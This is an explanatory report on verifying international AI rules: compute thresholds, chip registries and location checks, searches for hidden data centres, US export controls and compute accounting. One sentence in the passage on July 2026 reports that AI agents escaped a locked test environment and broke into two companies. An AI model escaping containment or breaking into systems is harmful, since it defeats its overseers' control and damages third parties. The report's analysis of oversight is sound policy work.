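# Verification for AI governance: the methods, who works on them, and the gaps

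## What does it mean to verify a rule about AI?

In AI governance, verification means checking whether a developer, data centre operator or state is following an agreed rule about AI, using evidence beyond its own word. The party being checked is the prover, and the party checking is the verifier. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) borrowed both terms from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. The prover can be a company or a government, and the verifier can be a regulator, a rival state or an international body. Under a treaty, each state would usually be both.

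Most of the rules under discussion concern AI models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training produces the model from data, and inference runs the finished model. Both use AI chips, which are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Developers and cloud companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings that supply power, cooling and a fast network. The network lets many chips share one job, or workload. People in the field call computing power "compute" and measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP.

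A simple rule might forbid any training run above a set number of FLOP unless it is declared to the verifier and tested for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect verification of such a rule to catch and deter breaches, and to let honest parties show that they are honest.

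Verification ends with a finding. Deciding how to respond to a breach is enforcement. The nuclear field also separates the two, with the International Atomic Energy Agency inspecting and states deciding how to respond. For AI, Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, an end to shared benefits and, at the extreme, cyber or military attack as possible responses. Verification and enforcement sometimes overlap. Some proposed hardware would block a forbidden job, so the same device would both check and enforce. A treaty can also treat a prover's refusal to admit inspectors as a breach, even though the refusal is not direct evidence of an illicit training run.

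Verifying that parties comply with a rule does not show that the rule is a good one. Every party could comply with the example rule, and a verifier could confirm it, but the danger would remain if the tests missed it or if developers learned to get the same abilities from smaller runs. Baker and colleagues leave the choice of rule to others. They also expect any fixed limit to become less effective as chips become more plentiful and algorithms improve, so they see verification as a way to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Harack and colleagues set aside agreements that concern only beliefs or intentions, because any method of verification needs something that a verifier could in principle observe.

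### The four subgoals

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four subgoals. Each one closes off a different way of breaking the example rule.

1. The verifier must confirm that declared models and outputs came about as the prover declared. A developer might report a run at half its true size, or hand the testers a weaker model than the one it trained. It might also cut one large run into a thousand jobs, each below the limit. Harack and colleagues think that testing a random sample of small jobs would be enough to expose a scheme of that size.
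2. The verifier must confirm that the declared models have the properties the rule requires. A developer might describe its run truthfully and hope that nobody notices that the model failed its tests, or never took them.
3. The verifier must account for all large-scale use of the data centres it knows about. Suppose a site has 20,000 chips and the period is 90 days, which makes 1.8 million chip-days. If the declared jobs explain only 1.2 million, the remaining 600,000 would keep more than 6,600 chips busy for the whole period, on a second run that nobody declared. Checking that the reported uses add up to the whole is called compute accounting.
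4. The verifier must establish that no large data centres exist beyond the known ones. A prover could pass every check at its declared sites and train the forbidden model in a building that the verifier has never heard of. Chips scattered over many small sites count too, if one party controls them together.

If all four hold, every large use of compute has been declared and every declared use complies, so no forbidden run can have taken place. A forbidden run remains possible if any one of them fails. The order also matters, because tests on a model show little if the prover trained a different one.

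A prover who wants to cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk of discovery, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest subgoal. If a verifier would catch a false declaration, an untested model or an undeclared job nine times in ten, but a hidden data centre only twice in ten, its overall chance is about two in ten, and better tests at the declared sites would not raise it. Baker and colleagues note an exception, in which a prover takes part of its compute from idle time at known sites and part from a small hidden site, staying below the threshold at each. They propose setting the threshold for each subgoal below the rule's threshold, for instance at half.

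Narrower rules need less verification. To check a cap on how many chips a country may own, a verifier needs only declarations of ownership and a search for hidden clusters, and does not need to know what the chips are doing. The example rule needs all four subgoals because it is a prohibition that depends on how the chips are used.

The framework also covers only "large-scale" activity, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. This exempts universities and owners of home computers, but they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when someone runs it on a small scale. RAND released the working paper before formal peer review. Its subgoals rest on logic and do not depend on experiment, but how well any method meets them is an empirical question. That question is still open for the six largely independent layers of checks that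 Baker and colleagues propose.

### Why computing power is the usual handle

An AI developer needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. A rule could in principle apply to any of them, but most proposals focus on compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons. Training frontier models requires compute, and the amount used has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips take up space and draw power, so outsiders can detect them. Chips cannot be copied as files can, so a government can withhold them. Compute comes in countable units. Few firms supply it, and one of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

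Baker and colleagues rank the inputs to AI by the size of their physical footprint and by how narrowly they serve large-scale AI, and only high-end chips do well on both. A dataset or an algorithm fits on a device that a person can carry, and a prover can hardly show that it has kept no copy. Electricity leaves a large physical trace, but everyone uses it, so accounting for it would mean prying into much that has nothing to do with AI.

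The case has weak points. Harack and colleagues warn that the best graphics processors for home computers are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so developers could get around a rule that covers only the specialised ones. They also assume, as a deliberately pessimistic premise, that developers will be able to spread one training run over many distant sites with little loss of efficiency, which would make the size of a building a poor guide to the size of a run. Developers can also rent capacity in a country outside the agreement. Finally, governments can withhold chips and already do so through export controls, which have made compute a matter of dispute between the states that would need to cooperate on verification.

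The agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on several of them. Miles Brundage is an author of both the RAND and the Oxford documents, and he, Baker, Harack and Trager all took part in the expert roundtable behind the UN brief. The argument for compute rests on physical facts that anyone can check, but a small group has developed it.

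### Secrets, and things that did not happen

Every method of verification faces two difficulties. One is that the evidence that would reassure the verifier may also reveal the prover's secrets. The most direct way to show that a training run was of the declared size and kind is to hand over the weights, data and code, which are the most valuable things an AI company owns. For a state, even the locations of its chips are sensitive, because a full list would help an enemy choose targets as well as help a verifier find missing chips.

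Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. They say its severity depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond what it needs, and how much the other side already knows. If a rival's spies have already learned everything an inspection would disclose, allowing the inspection does not reduce security. The tradeoff was severe for the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification protocol, in part because effective checks would have exposed civilian biotechnology's trade secrets to inspectors.

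Verifiers may also need to keep their tests secret. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge. A prover that sees the questions in advance can also train its model to pass them in a way that defeats the test's purpose.

Cryptography and secure hardware can partly protect each side's secrets during verification. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes how both sides can read the test code beforehand, run it on data that neither shows the other, and receive only the result. The program's designers can make it keep only that result, whereas a human inspector would remember whatever else he saw. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic have demonstrated such an exchange. Harack considers current versions good enough for ordinary commercial models but doubts that they would withstand a determined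 effort by the United States or China. Rival states would therefore still have to agree that the machine protecting their secrets is sound.

The other difficulty is that a verifier often has to establish that something did not happen. A state can prove it has a certain AI capability by demonstrating it, but to show that it lacks one, it can at best supply enough evidence to make the alternative unlikely. The example rule raises this difficulty because it mainly requires that there be no undeclared runs.

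Harack and colleagues describe two ways to verify that something did not happen. Verifiers can build the process around declarations, which are finite and make definite claims, and look separately for omissions and contradictions. They can also use the fact that chips are limited in number, so the more of them a prover can account for, the fewer are left for anything forbidden. This second method has a margin of error. Suppose a country holds a million AI chips and a verifier can account for 99 per cent of them. The missing one per cent is 10,000 chips, which is large-scale by the definition of Baker and colleagues. They suggest that a practical threshold might be much higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, since frontier developers were already near that scale in early 2025, but a higher threshold would let larger runs escape notice. The verifier must also know the total number of chips,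 and a secret chip factory would make that total wrong. Harack and colleagues can offer only a rough bound on secret production, based on the money and skilled staff that a country has left over from its known production.

### From the 2020 report to the 2026 letter

The field took shape with *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin, Wang et al., 2020), which followed a workshop in April 2019. By then AI companies had published many statements of ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. The report observes that people trust airliners because of the technology, laws and institutions behind them, which a publicity campaign could not replace. It therefore proposes that developers make verifiable claims, which are statements that could turn out false and that evidence can support or undermine. This is a looser standard than formal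 verification in computer science, where the goal is a mathematical proof.

The report sorts its ten recommendations into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. The institutional ones include third-party audits, exercises in which staff look for ways to misuse a system, rewards for people who report flaws, and sharing information about incidents. The software mechanisms include audit trails, which are records of how developers built and used a system, and research into how models work inside. The hardware proposals cover security features in AI chips, precise measurement of the compute a project uses, and public funding for university computing so that academics could test industry's claims. Most of these recommendations concern what a company can show its users, its regulators and the public about safety, security, fairness and privacy, but one question in the report is how a developer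 could know that its competitors were not cutting corners.

That question became urgent in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives, and Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324 by 2 August.

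Pacing means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities. The open letter's signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow the frontier as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those means, but did not ask for pacing to begin. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator thezvi, reproduces the text and endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. One count on the day of publication put the signatories at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. Support was thin across the workforce despite being strong at the top, though many employees may not have had time to sign.

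The letter never uses the word "verification", but its reasoning implies a need for it. The developers might all prefer a slower pace, yet each gains by racing ahead while the others hold back, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Harack and colleagues point out that cooperation can last in such a game if the parties meet repeatedly and can detect and punish cheating. In the theory, quicker detection makes future rounds weigh more in a player's present choice, so even impatient players do better by keeping the agreement. When Jason Wolfe of OpenAI signed the letter, he likewise concluded that domestic transparency would not stop an international race and that coordination between countries would have to be verifiable.

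Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the letter was too soft. He thought security measures and oversight would be futile once AI systems were improving themselves in earnest. He objects to the choice of rule. If he is right, a modest rule would fail even if it were well verified, and a stricter rule would need verification at least as much.

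The letter also left open what a verifier would have to check. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification tools, offers some candidates: that certain chips are running only inference, not training, that the model in use has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo has an interest in the demand for these tools, but its request to companies and governments is still reasonable, because some tools can check only one kind of claim, and engineers need to know which claims matter most.

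Governments had not answered by November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, then described a new dialogue with China on advanced AI. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models and had agreed on a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents. Both arrangements rely on what each government chooses to tell the other. Later that month, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argued in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the scope for US-China cooperation on cross-border risks.

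## How can chips be located and hidden data centres found?

Any agreement between the United States and China on large training runs would depend on a count of the chips that each side holds. A verifier can count them by following chips from the factory to the buildings that house them, or by searching for the buildings using satellite images, electricity records and suppliers' accounts. Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect following the chips to be more reliable. Their Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argues that a verifier can start with the few chip makers, whereas secret data centres may be hard to spot.

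*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods that serve one approach or the other, and groups them into three classes according to whose cooperation the verifier needs.

| Class | Whose cooperation the verifier needs | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Nobody's in the suspected state's government | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
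| Access-dependent | The suspected state's, to admit inspectors | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
| Hardware-dependent | The chip makers', to build the method into their products | Chip location tracking, automatic reports of forbidden uses |

Wasil and colleagues drew the list from published work on AI and arms control and from informal interviews, and they do not claim it is complete. They did not test any of the methods on AI chips or data centres.

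### From the factory to the data centre

A chip registry records the identity, owner and location of every AI chip. The maker enters a serial number at the factory, and each later holder, such as the server builder, the distributor or the data centre, signs for the chip and reports when it passes the chip on. This record, called the chain of custody, lets the verifier see who last held a missing chip. Inspectors at the factory would check that the number of chips registered matches the number made, since a chip smuggled out before registration would never appear in the registry.

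Scher and Thiergart propose that owners declare the chips already in use. International inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could begin this at once because it needs no new technology, but they would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

Inspectors could detect large losses by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a site declares 20,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing. If an inspector picks 100 entries from the registry at random and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding them all in place is only 0.6 per cent (0.95 to the power of 100). If only 100 chips are missing, the same sample would miss the loss about 60 per cent of the time, so detecting small losses reliably would require a much larger sample or a full count. The calculation also assumes that the operator cannot bring in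 the missing chips for the visit, which is a reason to arrive unannounced.

The US State Department has long made such checks on arms exports. Under its Blue Lantern programme, officials examine a sale before they grant the licence, before shipment and after delivery. Nvidia also visits customers' sites to see whether delivered chips are still there. Its visits are weaker evidence than a government's would be, because Nvidia earns money from the customers it checks.

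### Timing a reply

A verifier can also check a chip's location from a distance by measuring how quickly the chip answers a message. One of the verifier's servers, each at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret code that no other chip holds, and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 8 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,600 km there and back, so the chip is at most 800 km away.

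This gives only an upper limit on the distance, so the chip could be anywhere within 800 km of the server. It could be much closer, because cable detours, network equipment and the time the chip needs to sign all add delay. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. If several servers time the same chip, it must lie within the limit of every one, which narrows the area but still does not give an address.

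An operator can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near, while a slow one shows very little. The check works best where the whole circle of possible locations lies in permitted territory. For a server in Singapore, an 8-millisecond reply gives a circle with a radius of 800 km, which includes all of peninsular Malaysia and no part of China. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so if a server there received the same reply, the chip could still be in much of southern China. The verifier would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds to rule that out. A cautious verifier would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond and would increase the 8-millisecond radius to about 1,200 km.

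All of this depends on the private key staying inside the chip. If someone extracts it, a small computer in Singapore can sign the replies while the chip works in Shanghai. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem and think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first, a problem shared by every kind of hardware attestation. They see advantages over inspection, since nobody has to enter the data centre and the check need not reveal more than the chip's general area.

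A chip that stops responding is harder to interpret. It may have failed, its owner may have switched it off, or it may be being shipped to another country. The verifier learns only when the chip last responded and roughly where it was, so someone has to investigate in person.

### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia, which sells most of these chips, resisted building controls into them. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported the company's view that its chips do not have, and should not need, a switch that lets someone disable them remotely without the user's consent. A location check does not require such a switch, since answering a message gives the sender no power over the chip, but public debate has often linked the two.

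China's government made that connection too in July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. It cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips. The objection has some force whether or not the H20 has a backdoor. Tracking under US export law would let an American company, and through it the US government, locate chips in other countries, but would give those countries no comparable information about chips in the United States. A treaty between rivals would need servers and keys that both sides trust.

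In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that customers could choose to install, and repeated that its chips had no hardware for tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so the claim rests on Foster's memory of the talks.

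On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said the system already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and would let customers show their chips' identity and location in US government audits.

Fleet Intelligence began as a tool for running a data centre. Nvidia says the customer installs a small program on each server that sends readings such as temperature, power use and faults to Nvidia's cloud service. On the two newest generations of chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the program can also have the chip sign a statement that it is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, cannot do this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports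 that the software estimates location from the readings and from network delay. It also reports an earlier requirement for Southeast Asian cloud firms that wanted to become official Nvidia partners.

Nobody outside Nvidia can yet judge how well this works. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that Nvidia had given neither a timetable nor a method for the location checks, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* found no stated penalty for customers who refuse. The design also relies on customers to install the program, which a smuggler who buys servers through a shell company and ships them to China has no reason to do. Compulsory enrolment would help mainly by making unenrolled chips suspicious, but to identify them somebody would have to compare the enrolled chips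 with a list of all the chips sold.

Congress was close to making some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which Foster sponsors, dates from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence authorisation bill. The Trump administration had discussed the Act and two related bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final text, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The Act was then likely to become law, but the House and the Senate still had to pass the defence package, as they have done every year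 for half a century.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow a reliable check on whether someone has diverted the chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". It need not be electronic, so Commerce could choose a location check that times the chip's reply, or settle for periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, and that an operator who knows the date can arrange the evidence beforehand. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the bill does say "periodic", and nuclear inspectors rely on short notice for the same reason.

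The Act would also apply to chips exported or transferred after the requirement takes effect. Its wording seems to leave out chips that are already in foreign data centres and stay there.

### How many chips are already missing

Evidence about smuggled chips comes from prosecutors, journalists and people with a stake in the answer, and the sums differ enormously. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified $13.4 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors moving through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 450 chips. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At the same assumed price,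 $1 billion would buy more than 33,000 chips, well into the range that Baker and colleagues call large-scale.

The biggest sums concern Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts Megaspeed's reported purchases of Nvidia chips at $7.5 billion or more, and C4ADS linked the company to $4.6 billion of hardware. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Nvidia counted all of its chips at Megaspeed. Neither purchase figure measures smuggling, because the chips may still be in Malaysia, where Chinese customers can use them remotely. A count by Nvidia shows only where the chips were that day.

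Huang has also said publicly that there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In a letter to Nvidia in June 2026, the Senate Banking Committee contrasted this statement with a claim by Culper Research that China still drove more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year. Culper is a short-seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall, and its figure combines illegal diversion with sales to Southeast Asian intermediaries. Bloomberg has since found servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, in a Shanghai data centre. Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Gigabyte, which made the servers, confirmed it had first shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. This shows that diversion happens, but not how much.

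Software evidence has the same gap. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers could have smuggled the chips or rented them abroad, and these signs do not show which.

Far more chips are untracked in the weaker sense that nobody can check their location remotely. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s in clusters large enough to train advanced models. Fleet Intelligence covers little more than 100,000 chips worldwide. The units differ, since one Blackwell chip counts as several H100s, and ChinaTalk calls its own numbers illustrative. Its estimate of rented chips' share of China's total computing power was more than a third in April and about a fifth in November, when it used a new model. Even allowing for large errors, most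 chips are outside Fleet Intelligence's coverage. A registry created now would have to start with declarations that nobody could fully check, so a verifier would still have to look for undeclared sites.

### The search for undeclared sites

The search for hidden data centres can start with commercial satellites, which can show objects less than a metre across. That is enough detail to pick out specialised cooling units and deliveries of equipment. Wasil and colleagues think infrared images are especially promising, because chips turn the electricity they use into heat that is hard to hide. Software could scan images of a whole country for likely sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to check what states say about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. A treaty could also forbid states from interfering with one another's observation, as the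 START nuclear arms treaties did.

Large commercial data centres are already visible to outsiders. The research group Epoch AI tracks them, and ChinaTalk used its data to find that three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of the computing power at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants. Those operators were not hiding, but a state that wanted to conceal a site could build it underground and pump the heat into a large body of water. Heat also indicates only how much power a building uses, so it may not distinguish a data centre from a factory.

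Electricity records offer a second route. Suppose an H100-class chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. Megaspeed was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia, enough to run about 49,000 such chips. A verifier that knows a building's power supply can estimate the most computing it could do, and an unexplained load on the grid is a reason to investigate. Economists have similarly questioned China's growth figures when reported output did not match energy use. Wasil and colleagues warn that these estimates are coarse and may catch only large violations. The verifier also has to get the records, by spying if the state will not share them, and a prover can keep its load off the public grid by putting its data centre inside a power station.

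Customs records could also show a surge of chips into a region whose declared data centres cannot account for them, and banks could flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already do for suspected money laundering. Shell companies make the buyer harder to identify. Customs records also don't cover chips made domestically, which is a serious gap for China, or chips imported before tracking began. Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If that happens, officials could compare the two figures and ask about any site that uses far more power than its declared chips need.

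These searches can raise suspicion of a hidden data centre, but inspectors generally have to enter the building to confirm it, which, unlike the searches, requires the state's consent. Insiders may also come forward, and Wasil and colleagues list whistleblowers among the methods that don't need that consent.

Wasil and colleagues hope that the methods together will catch what each one alone would miss. How well this works depends on whether the methods fail for different reasons. If satellites miss 40 per cent of hidden sites and electricity records miss 40 per cent, and the failures are unrelated, only 16 per cent escape both. But a data centre built under a power station beside the sea might escape both, and a prover with the resources of a state would look for places like that. Nobody has published a measured detection rate for any of these searches against a state that was trying to hide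 a data centre. Wasil and colleagues call for exercises in which one team designs ways to evade the checks.

### One training run in many buildings

Decentralised training makes the search harder. Newer techniques reduce how much data the chips in a training run must exchange, so distant sites can train one model together. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium site that could join a large run. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, each site would draw about 7 megawatts, while a single site holding all the chips would draw 140 megawatts.

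Smaller sites give off less heat for satellites to detect and draw less power from the grid. Their owners can spread purchases over many companies so that no single order attracts attention, and inspectors have more sites to visit. Developers who may legally train large models will probably still prefer big data centres, which are more efficient. Under a ban, though, a verifier has to catch developers who are trying to break it, and Scher and Thiergart conclude that this might require monitoring even fairly small sites.

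A registry is less affected when chips are spread across many sites, because it counts them wherever they are. Twenty sites with 5,000 tracked chips each still add up to 100,000. Location checks also still work on each chip, but they do not show which chips are working together.

Untracked chips are not in the registry, location checks cannot reach them, and the customs records that might have revealed them are years old. Finding them depends on satellites, electricity records and informants. A prover with a large stock of untracked chips could spread them over small sites, which would weaken both chip tracking and the search for hidden data centres. The stock will lose some of its value as old chips fail and new ones outperform them, unless smugglers or secret factories replenish it. Scher and Thiergart list tracking and centralising existing chips among the tasks that governments would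 need to start early.

### Chips in one country, users in another

A verifier could locate all the chips and still not know who was using them. For example, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips because of US export controls rented them in Southeast Asia. A location check would have found nothing wrong, because the chips stayed where the law allowed them to be.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded on 16 November 2026 with an interim rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the terms. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that they know will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers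 it handles. The same limit applies to companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other listed countries. ChinaTalk equates it to about 760 H100s, far below the thousands of chips that most treaty proposals focus on. BIS counts data centres together if they share computing power or workloads, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster among several buildings.

BIS expects the supplier to obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them directly or through other companies. If a data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier must resolve the matter before going ahead. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the start of the rule, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials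 see a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports listing the parties, destination, product and quantity. Those reports form part of a registry, but they count chips by type and do not identify each one.

Lawyers have questioned the rule's legal basis. BIS had previously advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its regulations, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority. BIS says its restrictions have covered such services since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief. Nvidia says it is applying the rule worldwide and supports a law that would give the rule a firmer legal basis.

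Verification under the rule depends almost entirely on paperwork. Nobody measures how much computing power a customer uses, and a front company that hides its Chinese owner could pass the checks. The rule also exempts computing power that a customer uses only for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which videos or products to show people. This exemption could be very large. DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes the company to be ByteDance. Such a company needs recommender systems and also trains AI models. BIS would have to know what jobs the rented chips run to tell which of these they are used for, and it can't learn that from the chips' location or the tenant's name.

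## How can a company's use of computing power be accounted for?

Compute accounting checks that the chip-hours a company has available over a given period equal the chip-hours of its declared jobs plus the hours its chips stood idle. For example, a company with computing power equivalent to one million H100s has to account for 336 million chip-hours every 14 days.

A company's accounts of its computing power can balance and still be false. The company could leave a rented data centre out of the total, so that the total still matches the entries, or it could record a forbidden training run as work for customers. An auditor therefore has to check both the total and the entries.

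### Training totals and legal thresholds

Existing laws require much less than a full account of a company's computing power. A developer works out how many FLOP it used to train a model and compares the total with a legal threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, uses a threshold of 10^26. Suppose an H100 chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, a proportion called utilisation. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 7 million chip-hours, and one of 10^26 takes about 70 million. A company with a million H100s could finish the larger run in about three days.

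A threshold based on computing power is appealing because it can be measured. *Beyond the Threshold*, an essay on compute governance, argues that a developer either carried out a run of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) or did not, whereas a limit based on a model's abilities depends on disputed tests. Outsiders could once check the figure. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recalls that OpenAI published GPT-3's design, training method and data in 2020, and urges companies to return to that openness. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. When a developer keeps those numbers secret, a regulator has to rely on the developer's own total or on rough outside estimates.

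The total also depends on which work is counted towards each model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a base model, then 3 × 10^25 to turn it into a coding model and another 3 × 10^25 to turn it into a scientific one. Each finished model took 11 × 10^25, which is over California's threshold, and the whole project took 14 × 10^25. If the developer counted each stage as a separate run, it would report nothing above 8 × 10^25. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute that a project uses, while allowing some approximation. It cites only one earlier set of public guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the large developers.

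*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several ways to make a model more capable without a large training run. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. It can train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, or enlarge a trained model without starting again. It can also improve a model's answers by letting it do more computation for each one, which doesn't add to the training total. A law can count some of this computation, but the regulator then has to trace which earlier models each model was derived from.

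Better algorithms weaken a compute threshold even when nobody is trying to avoid it. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, far below California's threshold, and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, below the EU's as well. Governments can lower the threshold, but each time they do, it covers more developers whose models are no longer near the frontier.

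### Verified compute allocation disclosures

A threshold for single training runs also ignores much of what an AI company does with its chips. Researchers run experiments to find better algorithms and data, and AI agents now do part of that research. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed accounting for all of a company's compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published a week later, describes how a company could account for its compute this way.

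The company would start by logging every job. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. An entry for a research job also lists its code and datasets, any AI agent that started it, and any jobs or agents it started. An entry for inference names the model, gives the number of tokens and includes the transcript, unless an agreement with the user forbids keeping it. Entries for customers' use also record whether the company later trained on the results, since a company could otherwise produce training data and log the work as customer use.

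Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Staff and AI systems sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that do not. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes machines that are spare or down and new racks not yet in use. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after it slows its research.

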